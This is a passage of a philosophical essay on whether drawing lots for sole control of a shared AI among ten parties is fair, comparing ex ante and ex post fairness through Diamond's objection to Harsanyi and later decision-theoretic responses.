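# Equal chances or equal shares: the fairness of drawing lots for control of a shared AI

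## The problem and the ideas it needs

Drawing lots is an old way of deciding who gets something that several people want and only some can have. The United States gave out public land in Oklahoma by lottery in 1901 and radio licences by lottery in the 1980s, and Dutch universities long used lots to fill oversubscribed degree courses. Philosophers and economists have argued since at least the 1960s about when such draws are fair and why, mostly using small cases such as a coin toss between two people or one kidney for two patients. The same question would arise on a much larger scale if several parties with conflicting aims had to share one powerful AI and someone proposed drawing lots for it. Every party would have the same chance of winning, but the winner would get everything and the rest nothing.

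### Ten parties and one AI

Take ten parties, numbered 1 to 10, who share a single AI and want different things from it. They have three options:

- (a) They appoint party 1 to direct the AI alone.
- (b) They draw lots for sole control, with one ticket each.
- (c) Each party steers a tenth of what the AI does.

| Option | Chance of sole control | Expected share of control | Worst outcome for a party | Parties left with nothing |
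|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Appoint party 1 | Party 1: 100%; the others: 0% | Party 1: all of it; the others: none | Party 1: all of it; the others: nothing | 9 |
| (b) Draw lots | 10% each | One tenth each | Nothing | 9 |
| (c) Split the steering | 0% each | One tenth each | One tenth | 0 |

A party's expected share is the average of the shares it might end up with, weighted by their probabilities. Under (b) this is 1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10. Under (c) each party is certain to get a tenth, so it is 1 × 1/10 = 1/10. The two options therefore give every party the same expected share, but under (b), whichever ticket is drawn, one party gets the whole and the other nine get nothing.

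The draw therefore ends with the same pattern of shares as appointing party 1, though the winner may be a different party. Someone who cares only about that pattern has no reason to prefer (b) to (a), a conclusion the economist Peter Diamond found unacceptable. Someone who cares only about expected shares, meanwhile, has no reason to prefer (c) to (b). Much of the dispute over lotteries is about which of these two preferences to accept.

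Option (c) assumes that the parties can split the AI's work by time, computing budget or subject. This is doubtful for some decisions, since an AI cannot, say, allow one tenth of a rival AI to exist. The example sets this difficulty aside at first because it would obscure the comparison between a chance and a share.

A *party* is any person, group or state with a claim to direct the shared AI. *Control* is the power to decide what the AI aims at and does, including the power to overrule everyone else. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a tentative note from a research organisation, describes how one body might gain that control. Whoever first builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) must choose the constitution or set of instructions it will follow. The obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the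 final say on how to interpret unclear passages and whether to change the text. If AI then improved fast enough to put the project far ahead of every rival, the board could in effect become a world government.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, use two terms that help describe the effects of a draw. *Concentration* means that income or influence becomes more unequal, up to the limit where one nation, organisation or individual controls everything. *Permutation* means that future wealth and influence depend less on who has them now. An equal draw among unequal parties produces both, because each party has the same chance of winning whatever it holds now, and the winner gets everything. In a footnote, they imagine each person drawing a name from an urn containing everybody's name and taking over the named person's endowment. The poor gain on average,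 but they remark that people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons typically want less inequality, which swapping a few of the poor with a few of the rich does not achieve.

### Who directs the strongest systems in 2026

At the end of 2026 private companies direct the strongest AI systems, and small groups within them hold most of the formal power. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November. Its seven co-founders jointly own one special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes, so buyers of ordinary shares generally cannot change the result of a vote, according to the company's filing (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). An independent trust appoints and removes four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes settle the other three. The prospectus does not make clear who would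 decide whether to release a powerful but dangerous model (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a non-profit foundation appoints and removes every director. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release, though a safety committee within the foundation can halt a release. The US government has largely left the companies to regulate themselves but insists that they disclose security incidents (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*). None of these three reports mentions a government or company that has adopted or formally proposed a draw for control. The sharing schemes that VandeHei and Allen describe concern money. Anthropic has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund, Elon Musk has promised every American child a share of SpaceX, and Altman has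 suggested a 5 per cent government stake in OpenAI. Forethought does discuss how to share control, and favours fixed, weighted votes for a coalition of democratic countries under an interim agreement.

Estimates of how likely control is to narrow to very few people are guesswork. *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 per cent, assuming that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The figure comes from gut estimates and a simple model that uses more gut estimates as inputs, so it deserves little weight. The breakdown is perhaps more informative. Most of the estimated risk involves a head of government, and routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8 per cent, mainly because a company would have to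 get past its own government.

### Before the draw and after it

*Ex ante* fairness is fairness in people's chances before a draw, and *ex post* fairness is fairness in what they actually have afterward. The computer scientists Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026) give each idea a precise measure in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*. They study a group that must choose one location for a shared facility, and they measure how badly each member fares by the distance between that member's position and the chosen location. The positions can be physical places or stances in a political debate.

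Let c_i be the cost to member i. The ex ante measure, max_i E[c_i], is the highest expected cost of any member. The ex post measure, E[max_i c_i], is the average, over all possible draws, of the cost to the worst-off member. The ex post measure can never be lower than the ex ante measure, because it takes the highest cost in every draw, while a member's expected cost averages that member's good and bad draws.

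Suppose a group has two members, one at −1 and the other at 1, and a coin toss decides whose position the group adopts. The winner is at distance 0 from the outcome and the loser is at distance 2. Each member's expected distance is 1, the same as if the group adopted the midpoint, so the toss is as good as the midpoint by the ex ante measure. It is twice as bad by the ex post measure, because one member always ends up at distance 2.

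The same arithmetic works for the ten parties if a party's cost is the part of control that it lacks:

| Option | Highest expected cost | Expected highest cost |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Appoint party 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (b) Draw lots | 0.9 | 1 |
| (c) Split the steering | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The draw ties with the split in one column and with the outright appointment in the other.

These figures give every tenth of control the same value, but a party may well not. *Expected utility* accounts for this by multiplying the value of each possible outcome to the party by its probability and adding the results. It is higher under (c) for a party that badly needs some say and cares much less about having more, and higher under (b) for a party whose project is worthless without full control. Bostrom and colleagues think that most people are like the first party when it comes to power, and would prefer guaranteed power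 over their own life to a one-in-ten chance of power over ten lives.

Option (b) is a case of *random dictatorship*, a rule that picks one party at random and does what that party wants. It appeals to theorists partly because it gives nobody a reason to lie. A party's stated wish matters only if that party is picked, and then it gets exactly what it asked for. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that, when there are at least three alternatives and nobody is indifferent between any two, random dictatorship is the only rule that treats every voter alike, never rewards a false report, and never selects an outcome that everybody likes less than some other available one. Gibbard did not recommend the rule for real elections, and thought it left too much to chance.

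In the location problem too, preventing misreporting limits what a rule can guarantee. A rule that always returned the midpoint between the two most extreme reports would invite people to exaggerate their positions. On a straight line, the best rule that gives nobody an incentive to misreport can guarantee only that the expected highest distance stays within 1.5 times the ideal. A coin toss between the two extreme positions does achieve the ideal ex ante, when the measure is the highest expected distance for any one person. Barak and Talgam-Cohen also proved that this advantage fades as the number of dimensions grows. When people can differ in very many respects at once, no rule that removes the incentive to misreport, random or not, guarantees appreciably more by either measure than letting one fixed member decide. This is a worst-case result about distances, and applying it directly to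 an AI would be a stretch. Still, parties who disagree about what an AI should do are likely to disagree about many things at once, so a one-dimensional example may make drawing lots look better than it is.

### Fair procedures, fair chances and fair outcomes

A lottery can be fair in how it is run, in the chances it gives participants, or in what they end up with. A lottery that is fair in one of these ways may be unfair in another.

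Procedure concerns how the organisers treat the parties, including whether they apply the same rules to everyone, hear each party and keep the draw free of rigging. This is separate from whether the chances are equal. The procedure can be clean even if larger parties have more tickets in the urn, provided the official draws honestly and in public. If the official draws in secret, the losers can't check the result, even when every party had the same chance. People seem to care about fair procedure for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* cites 1988 work by the social psychologists Lind and Tyler, in which people in many cases cared more about being treated fairly by an institution than about how they fared in the end.

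Equal chances in each draw do not guarantee equal chances overall. Le Blevennec (2023), in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*, discusses a case from the philosopher Gerard Vong. Two sailors, A and B, fall overboard from a ship with a single buoy, and the captain draws lots. B wins. Before the captain can throw the buoy, C and D fall in, and the captain holds a second draw among B, C and D. Each draw gives everyone in it an equal chance. Yet A and B each had one chance in six overall (1/2 × 1/3), while C and D each had one in three, only because they fell in later. The ten parties could face the same problem. If an eleventh party arrived after the draw and secured a new draw against the winner alone, it would have one chance in two, while each of the original ten would have had one in twenty.

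We can judge an outcome separately from the procedure only if we have an independent standard for it, and sometimes we have none. For example, neither team in a game has a claim of justice to start, so a fair coin toss completely settles which team does. The political philosopher John Rawls called this pure procedural justice. According to the entry *Procedural justice* (2015) in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, he illustrated it with a lottery, where the result is just whoever wins, provided the organisers conducted the draw fairly. Rawls contrasted such cases with dividing a cake, which has a standard (equal slices) and a procedure that secures it (whoever cuts takes the last slice), and with a criminal trial, which has a standard (convict the guilty and acquit the innocent) but no procedure that always meets it.

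If control of a shared AI is like the right to start a game, nine parties left with nothing after an honest draw have no ground for complaint. If it is like the cake, they have done badly by a standard that existed before the draw.

Philosophers who think that the parties do have prior claims still disagree about what happens to a party's claim when it loses the draw. For John Broome, a claim is a reason to give someone a good because others owe it to that person, and a fair chance gives the claim a "surrogate satisfaction" when there is not enough of the good for everyone. Vong, as Le Blevennec explains, distinguishes two kinds of claim. A procedural claim is a claim to appropriate treatment, and fair chances satisfy it before the result is known. A benefit claim is a claim to the good itself. Only the good can satisfy it, and its holder still has it after losing a fair lottery. On Vong's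 view, the nine of the ten parties that lose could accept that the draw treated them properly and still have an unmet claim to a say over the AI.

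## One prize and two equal people: Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

Peter Diamond published a two-page comment in 1967 objecting to a theorem by another economist, John Harsanyi. The theorem is a well-known argument for judging a risky policy by adding up how well everyone does under it. Diamond thought a coin toss between two people was enough to show that this method is wrong, and his objection required him to reject one of Harsanyi's premises.

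### Harsanyi's theorem

A *prospect* is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A coin toss for a prize is a prospect, and so is being certain to get it. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, connected two kinds of ranking: how good prospects are for each person, and how good they are for society as a whole. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the theorem with three premises:

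- The ranking for each person obeys expected utility theory.
- The ranking for society obeys expected utility theory too.
- *Ex ante Pareto* holds. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good for society. If it is also better for somebody, it is better for society.

A ranking obeys expected utility theory if it satisfies four axioms, which *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) states in words. The ranking must compare any two prospects (completeness). If prospect p is no worse than q, and q is no worse than r, then p must be no worse than r (transitivity). A small enough change in the probabilities must not reverse a definite ranking (continuity). And if one prospect is better than another, adding the same chance of some third prospect to both must not change which is better (*independence*). Given all four,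 we can assign each outcome a number, its utility, so that the better of two prospects is always the one with the higher expected utility.

The conclusion is that the value of a prospect p for society is a weighted sum:

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b

Here Uᵢ(p) is the expected utility of prospect p for person i, each weight aᵢ is positive, and b is a constant that does not affect comparisons. The premises do not make the weights equal. For that we also need impartiality, the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being.

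It may seem surprising that premises which never mention addition lead to a sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof that needs little mathematics. Take two people, Ann and Bob. Score each person's outcomes from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best), and score society's outcomes from 0 (both have their worst) to 1 (both have their best). Ann might get something worth a to her, and Bob something worth s to him. Now compare two ways of using a coin:

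- *Together*: on heads Ann and Bob both get these things, and on tails both get their worst.
- *Apart*: on heads Ann gets hers and Bob gets his worst, and on tails it is the other way round.

Ann and Bob each have an even chance of getting their own thing under either arrangement, so by ex ante Pareto, Together and Apart are equally good for society. Since social value follows expected utility theory and tails is worth 0 in Together, Together is worth half the value of both people getting their things. Apart is worth half the value of Ann alone getting hers plus half the value of Bob alone getting his. The halves cancel, so the value of both getting their things is the sum of the two separate values.

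We still need the value to society of Ann alone getting hers. Bob has his worst outcome whatever happens, so only Ann's ranking matters. Her scale is built so that something worth a is exactly as good for her as a probability a of her best outcome. Its value to society is therefore a times Ann's weight, which is the value to society of Ann alone having her best outcome. The same reasoning gives the value of Bob alone getting his.

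People who care about equal outcomes will object to the claim that Together and Apart are equally good, since under Apart one person always wins while the other loses. Diamond objects to a different step. If there is a single prize, Apart is a coin toss for it, and Diamond denies that the toss's value to society is just the average of the values of its two possible results.

The economist Amartya Sen raised a separate difficulty. He doubted that the theorem's utilities, which come from rankings of gambles, measure well-being. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no exact scale before decision theory supplied one, so the dispute is largely about words. We can set it aside here because Diamond's example arises on either view. Even if utility rises more and more slowly with well-being, the winner's and loser's utilities add up to the same total whoever wins.

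### Adding before the toss and adding after it

There are two ways to compute Harsanyi's sum. The ex ante way is to work out each person's expected utility and then add across people. The ex post way is to add up everyone's utility in each possible state, such as heads or tails, and then average over the states. If q(s) is the probability of state s, and uᵢ(s) is person i's utility in it, already multiplied by that person's weight, then

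Σᵢ Σₛ q(s)uᵢ(s) = Σₛ q(s) Σᵢ uᵢ(s)

The two sides contain the same terms in a different order, so they are always equal. They can differ under the measures of Barak and Talgam-Cohen, which depend only on the worst-off member.

The equality depends on everyone using the same probabilities. In an example from Mongin and Pivato's *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, A thinks state 1 has probability 0.6, and B thinks it has probability 0.4. A policy gives A 20 and B −10 in state 1, and the reverse in state 2. Each expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8, so the ex ante total is 16, but the actual total is 10 in either state. Mongin and Pivato explain that when two people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, the theorem's premises generally contradict one another. A fair coin avoids this problem because A and B can agree on the odds.

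### Diamond's example

Two people, A and B, would benefit equally from a prize that only one of them can have. Getting it is worth 1 to either of them and not getting it is worth 0. A government can toss a fair coin, giving the prize to A on heads and B on tails, or it can give the prize to A without a toss.

| Option | | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | A | 1 | 0 | ½ |
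| | B | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| | Total | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Give it to A | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Total | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With equal weights, the ex ante sum is ½ + ½ = 1 for the toss and 1 + 0 = 1 for the outright gift. The ex post sum is 1 in every state under both options. A society that follows Harsanyi must therefore be indifferent between the toss, the gift, and a biased coin that gives A 99 chances in 100. If tossing the coin lowers the sum even slightly, the society must prefer to give A the prize without a toss. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives B a "fair shake".

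Robert Strotz had used this example, or very similar ones, some years earlier to raise a puzzle about just incomes. Diamond turned it against Harsanyi. Mongin and Pivato point out that the example is a problem for much more than utilitarianism. Suppose we stop summing utilities and keep only two ideas: that it makes no difference to society whether A or B has the prize, and that two options are equally good if they turn out equally well in every state. The toss and the gift are still equally good. Even a committed egalitarian who looks only at final results must be as indifferent between them as Harsanyi, since each option ends with one winner and one loser.

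### The premise Diamond rejects

Diamond can accept that individuals obey expected utility theory, and he can accept ex ante Pareto. What he rejects is independence as a requirement on society's ranking. It follows from independence that replacing one possible result of a gamble with an equally good one leaves the value of the gamble unchanged. The argument against the coin then takes three steps:

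1. It is as good for society that B has the prize as that A has it.
2. Start with the prospect "A on heads, A on tails" and replace the tails result with "B". By independence, the new prospect is as good as the old one.
3. The old prospect is the outright gift and the new one is the coin toss, so the two are equally good.

Diamond accepts step 1 and denies step 2. In the decision theory of the statistician Leonard Savage, the axiom corresponding to step 2 is the *sure-thing principle*. Under this principle, when we compare two options, we should ignore any state in which they have the same result. The toss and the gift both give the prize to A on heads, so we ignore heads. On tails, the toss gives it to B and the gift gives it to A. These results are equally good, so the options tie.

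The principle is attractive because heads and tails exclude each other. Wine may improve a steak eaten with it, but a prize that A would have received on heads can't improve or spoil what happens on tails, because only one of the two ever happens. Diamond's example challenges this reasoning by making the value of what happens on one side of the coin depend on what would have happened on the other. Giving the prize to B on tails is valuable partly because A would have received it on heads. If B were also going to receive it on heads, giving it to B on tails would complete an act of favouritism.

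### Harsanyi's replies

Harsanyi answered in 1975 that anyone who judges on behalf of society must meet the ordinary standards of rationality, and he took independence to be one of them. Sen replied that this begged the question, since the dispute was about what those standards are. Sen seems right, because when one person gambles with their own prospects, nobody else can complain of having had no chance. Independence could therefore be a good rule for private gambles but a bad one for distributing prizes.

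Harsanyi also replied that a lottery has already taken place. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, quote him asking why an official's lottery should be fairer than the "great biological lottery produced by nature". The reply draws on a second theorem of his, in which an impartial observer ranks societies without knowing which member he or she will be, with an equal chance of being anyone. Giving the prize to A outright is already an even gamble for that observer, who has a one in two chance of being A.

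Harsanyi supported this with an imagined policy of shuffling people's genes at random. Few people would think it morally better than leaving genes as nature distributed them. Epstein and Segal agree about the genes but reach a different conclusion. If we think of people before birth, the natural distribution of genes already gave everyone a chance, and a second draw may add nothing or even make matters worse. Someone can accept this and still value the first draw.

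But it is hard to see how nature held a draw for the prize. The even chance belongs to an imaginary observer, while B, an actual person with a claim to the prize, never had a chance of getting it. The reply could also be used to excuse nepotism, since an official who gave every prize to a cousin could tell everyone else that they might have been born a cousin.

A follower of Harsanyi can still recommend tossing a coin in many real cases because of the effects. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman named Holmes helped force passengers off an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial said the crew should have drawn lots, partly because lots guard against "partiality and oppression". Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, mentions that a fair draft may improve recruits' morale. Harsanyi's sum can include all such benefits as ordinary consequences. To isolate what Diamond adds,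 suppose that the official is unbiased and that nobody will ever learn how the choice was made. The case for the coin is probably weaker then, but B still has an even chance under one option and no chance under the other. Harsanyi has to hold that this makes no moral difference in itself.

### Putting fairness into the outcome

Some philosophers and economists accept Diamond's verdict on the coin but try to save independence. John Broome proposes describing the outcomes more fully. "A has the prize and B lost a fair draw" is then a different outcome from "A has the prize and the official passed B over". If being passed over is a harm of size k, Harsanyi's total falls to 1 − k for the outright gift but stays at 1 for the toss, so the toss now ranks higher. The sure-thing argument no longer applies, because the toss and the gift no longer have the same result on heads.

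Redescribing outcomes in this way may make independence too easy to satisfy. Whenever a preference seems to break the axiom, we can find some difference between the outcomes and add it to their descriptions, so that the preference no longer breaks it. An axiom that no preference could break would not support Harsanyi's conclusion or any other. Broome guards against this by distinguishing two outcomes only where it is rational to care about the difference between them. It is surely rational to care about being treated unfairly. But then we decide the case by a moral judgement about fairness, and describe the outcomes so that independence fits that judgement.

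A more technical difficulty is that the new outcomes cannot all be combined. Expected utility theory requires a ranking of every mixture of outcomes, including impossible ones, such as one in which A is certain to get the prize and B has lost a fair draw for it. Karni notes that Broome himself saw the root of the problem, which is that the unfairness of what happens on heads may not be a feature of that outcome, since it depends on what would have happened on tails.

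Karni instead places fairness in the procedure, treating ways of allocating the prize, such as "give it to A" or "toss a coin", as the basic objects of choice. People's rankings obey expected utility theory when a gamble decides which procedure to use, but the value of a procedure to a person need not rise in proportion to the chance it gives them. In Karni's illustration, a procedure that gives A a chance p of the prize is worth √p to A and √(1 − p) to B. Giving the prize to A outright therefore has a total value of 1 + 0 = 1, while tossing a coin has a total value of √½ + √½, or about 1.41, which is the highest total any odds can produce.

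This requires distinguishing a coin toss that is the procedure from one that selects the procedure. Karni explains the distinction with an example from Machina's (1989) *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. A mother has one ticket to Disney World and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She can toss a coin in front of them, or toss it in another room and announce who is going. The odds are the same, but after the hidden toss the children know only that their mother picked one of them. She may well prefer to toss the coin where they can see it.

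Karni's theory also differs from most others in letting individuals care about fairness to other people. For example, three patients need one kidney, and patient A has a 40 per cent chance under either of two lotteries. In one, B has a 60 per cent chance and C has none, and in the other, B and C have 30 per cent each. A might prefer the lottery that is fairer to B and C, and an experiment could test whether people do. One drawback is that if A and B cared only about getting the prize and valued chances in strict proportion to their size, the toss and the gift would tie again. Whether passing B over was unfair would then depend on whether A or B cared about fair procedures. The theory keeps independence but applies it only to gambles between procedures, so independence no longer has any bearing on whether to toss the coin.

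### Machina's mother and the second toss

People who reject independence for society's preferences can be accused of inconsistency. Suppose the mother thinks tossing a coin is better than giving the ticket to Abigail. She tosses it, and Abigail wins. She can then give Abigail the ticket or toss again, and by her own view tossing is better. If she follows that preference after every toss, nobody ever gets the ticket. If she expects to abandon her plan after the first toss, she doesn't seem to have had a sensible plan.

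In Machina's version, Benjamin asks for another toss on these grounds, and his mother refuses because he has had his chance. Her refusal makes sense if what she should do now can depend on risks that people have already run. The charge of inconsistency rests on the assumption that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, which decision theorists call *consequentialism*, in a narrow sense of the word. Machina rejects this assumption, so on his view Benjamin's mother can prefer the coin at the start and still stand by its result.

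Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, support the mother with a calculation. If her policy is to toss again whenever Abigail wins the first toss, Abigail needs to win twice, so her chance is ½ × ½ = ¼ and Benjamin's is ¾. The second toss would make the whole procedure unfair, even though it looks fair taken alone. Benjamin would gain from it much as the late swimmers in the buoy case gained from the captain's second draw.

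Bradley and Stefánsson also consider a harder case with three people. An official can give R the full prize, worth 1, or toss a coin between B and G for a slightly smaller prize, worth 1 − ε. An official who wants to spread the chances more evenly might choose to toss. But if B wins, the official could still switch to R and avoid the small loss, and the reasons for tossing the coin no longer seem to apply. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that switching would destroy the benefit of the toss, because B and G had real chances only if the official was going to honour the result. Likewise, each of the ten parties has one chance in ten of controlling the AI only if the other nine, or whoever holds the AI before the draw, would in fact hand over control if that party won.

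This defence seems to work. The mother has to give up a rule that many decision theorists find compelling, but ordinary ideas of fairness depend on the past all the time. Someone who paid for a cake has a better claim to it than someone who didn't, even though the future possibilities for the cake are the same.

### A social value that is not a sum

Epstein and Segal take the most direct route, dropping independence for society but keeping expected utility theory for individuals and a strong form of ex ante Pareto. In place of independence they put two weaker conditions. The first is that if society is indifferent between two prospects, a ⅓–⅔ mixture of them is as good as a ⅔–⅓ mixture. The second is that if society is indifferent between two prospects but people disagree about which is better for them, a fair coin toss between the two is better than either. From these assumptions and a technical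 continuity condition, they prove that social value must be a quadratic function of people's expected utilities, so it can include squares and products of those utilities as well as the utilities themselves.

Their simplest example has one free parameter, λ, which is at least 0 and less than 1:

W = λ × (sum of the squares of everyone's expected utility) + (sum of uᵢuⱼ over all ordered pairs of different people)

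In Diamond's case, giving the prize outright to one person yields expected utilities of 1 and 0, so W = λ. The toss gives each person an expected utility of ½, so W = λ(¼ + ¼) + 2 × ¼ = ½ + ½λ. The toss is therefore better by ½(1 − λ). This advantage disappears only as λ approaches 1, where the function ranks prospects as Harsanyi's sum does.

The formula also gives the largest loss society should accept in order to hold the toss. Suppose that holding the toss shrinks the prize to a fraction k of its value. The toss is then worth k²(½ + ½λ), and society should still hold it as long as k is above √(2λ/(1 + λ)). For λ = 0.9 it should accept a loss of up to about 2.7 per cent of the prize, and for λ = 0.5 a loss of up to about 18 per cent. The axioms don't determine which of these is reasonable. The calculation also assumes that we can say one person is twice as well off as another.

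Epstein and Segal can also avoid the endless tossing, but staying consistent can work against the loser. In one of their examples, two people need one indivisible unit of health, worth 10, and there are also two units of money to divide. One unit of money is worth 2 to a person and two units are worth 3. Social value is the product of the two people's expected utilities. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. But once person 1 has won the toss, the product is higher if person 2 gets both units of money, since 10 × 3 = 30 is more than 12 × 2 = 24. To keep to its plan, society has to revise the formula after the toss to u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂, which gives extra weight to the winner. The loser's earlier chance of winning therefore counts against compensating them afterwards. Anyone who thinks that losing a fair draw strengthens a person's claim to what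 remains should find this hard to accept.

### Keeping the sum and changing what a chance is worth

Bradley and Stefánsson show how one can prefer the toss while still adding up what is good for each person. They suggest that a half-chance of a prize is often worth more than half as much as the prize. If the prize is worth 1 to each of A and B, and a half-chance of it is worth 0.6, the toss scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and the gift scores 1, so a utilitarian should toss the coin. On this account, the individuals themselves depart from expected utility theory, under which a half-chance is worth exactly half as much as the prize.

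To get Diamond's verdict from a sum, the first part of a person's chance has to be worth more than the last part, as the first slice of bread is to someone hungry. Aversion to risk can have the opposite effect. People who dislike risk for its own sake may value a half-chance at less than half the prize. If a chance p is worth p² to them, the toss scores ¼ + ¼ = ½, half as much as giving the prize to A. A utilitarian who wanted to spare people risk would then have a reason against lotteries.

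Bradley and Stefánsson find support for this in a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg. Ten black and ten red balls are split between two urns, ten to an urn, in unknown proportions. A coin toss selects an urn, and someone draws a ball from it. You can bet on red, bet on black, or bet on red if the coin lands heads and on black if it lands tails. Many people prefer the last bet because it fixes their chance of winning at exactly one half. Bradley and Stefánsson read this as a liking for chances spread evenly across the possible situations, and they explain Diamond's preference as the same liking applied across people.

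The comparison is suggestive, but it does not obviously explain fairness. Suppose A's chance of winning is p and B's is 1 − p. Chances have diminishing value for A, so A's chance is worth √p to A, while B's is worth 1 − p to B. The sum √p + (1 − p) is highest when A's chance is ¼ and B's is ¾. A utilitarian would therefore have to give B three times A's chance, although both would benefit equally from the prize, and A could reasonably call that unfair. Maximizing the sum leads to an equal draw only if people value chances alike, or if we stipulate that a chance is equally good for everyone, whatever they think of it.

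On this theory a chance is good in itself, so B benefits from the toss even if A wins it. This is close to Broome's idea of surrogate satisfaction. Harsanyi's sum cannot include this kind of good, and a loser might doubt that the benefit amounts to much.

### What follows for the AI draw

Diamond's reasoning extends from two people to ten parties. Suppose they have equally strong claims to the AI and would benefit equally from controlling it. If sole control is worth 1 and no control is worth 0, Epstein and Segal's function assigns λ to the appointment and 0.9 + 0.1λ to the draw, so the draw scores higher for every permitted λ. Option (b) can therefore be better than option (a) even though it leaves just as many parties with nothing. It may not be better if party 1 would use the AI much better than the others, because the expected loss from choosing by lot could outweigh the gain in fairness.

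Diamond's example has no counterpart to option (c), in which each party steers a tenth of what the AI does, because the prize is indivisible. Bradley and Stefánsson likewise defend equal chances for a case in which "dividing between them is not an option". Suppose A and B could each have half the prize for certain, and that half is worth ½ to each of them. Each would then have an expected utility of ½, the same as under the toss. Diamond objected that giving A the prize outright denied B a fair shake, but B would have no such complaint about getting half. For the ten parties, if a tenth of control is worth a tenth as much as all of it, Epstein and Segal's function gives the split and the draw the same value, 0.9 + 0.1λ, because it depends only on expected utilities, which are the same under both.

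## Equal chances with unequal endings: why the outcome still matters

If every party can expect the same from the split and the draw, anyone who still thinks the split is better must care about outcomes as well as chances. We can isolate that concern by keeping everyone's chances the same and changing only whether people win together or at each other's expense.

### Two coins with the same odds

Suppose that Ann and Bob each want a prize worth 1. In the Apart arrangement from the proof of Harsanyi's theorem, exactly one of them gets a prize, while in the Together arrangement, either both do or neither does.

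| Arrangement | | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apart | Ann | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| | Bob | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| | Gap | 1 | 1 | |
| Together | Ann | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| | Bob | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| | Gap | 0 | 0 | |

Someone who looks only at chances must be indifferent between Together and Apart. An *ex post egalitarian*, who thinks it bad in itself for some people to end up worse off than others, prefers Together. Otsuka and Voorhoeve, in *Equality versus Priority*, quantify this preference with a method from Fleurbaey's *Assessing Risky Social Situations* (2010). The method scores each possible result by the level of utility that would be just as good if everyone had it. Suppose that one person at 1 and the other at 0 is as good as both at 0.4, which is below the average of 0.5 because the inequality counts against it. Apart always ends this way, so it scores 0.4. Together leaves both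 people at 1 or both at 0, with equal chances, so it scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5.

But if Together lands tails, neither Ann nor Bob has a prize. The ex post egalitarian must say that this is better in one respect than only Ann having a prize, although it is worse for Ann and no better for Bob. According to the *levelling-down objection*, nothing about such a change is good, so inequality is not bad in itself. Otsuka and Voorhoeve accept that the change is better in one respect, because they think it unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, and this unfairness disappears when everyone is equally badly off. But they do not think that levelling down is therefore better overall. In the numbers above, nobody having a prize scores 0 and one person having a prize scores 0.4, so equality is not a sufficient reason to take Ann's prize away.

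The philosopher Derek Parfit described *prioritarianism*, which avoids the levelling-down objection. Prioritarians hold that benefits matter more the worse off people are in absolute terms, whatever others have. Parfit compared this to breathing at high altitude, which is just as hard even if nobody lives lower down. But a prioritarian who applies the view to final results cannot prefer Together. If w(1) and w(0) are the moral values of a person having and lacking a prize, Apart is worth w(1) + w(0), and Together is worth ½ × 2w(1) + ½ × 2w(0), which is the same. Someone who is sure that Together is fairer therefore has some reason to put up with the objection.

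Otsuka and Voorhoeve describe a more realistic version of the choice. A parent has two children, each with an even chance of developing a disability. A healthy child would have a utility of 70 in the suburbs and 60 in the city. A disabled child would have 30 in the suburbs and 39 in the city, which has specialist care. Each child's expected utility is therefore 50 in the suburbs and 49.5 in the city. Otsuka and Voorhoeve favour the suburbs if both children will have the same outcome, but the city if exactly one will be disabled. On their illustrative figures, a utility of 70 for one child and 30 for the other is only as good as 45 for both, while 60 and 39 is as good as 47 for both.

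### Choosing as if we knew the result

When exactly one child will be disabled, moving to the city violates ex ante Pareto, because the suburbs are better in expectation for both children. Diamond could accept that principle and gave up independence instead. In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue that ex ante Pareto is wrong in cases like this.

In their example, two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, will soon go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives both of them one of her two medicines. The safe medicine leaves each child with considerably impaired sight, worth 0.8. The risky medicine leaves one child with excellent sight, worth 1, and the other with a severe impairment, worth 0.65, and each child is equally likely to get the better result. The risky medicine's expected value for each child is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.65 = 0.825, which is more than 0.8,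 so by ex ante Pareto Teresa should use it.

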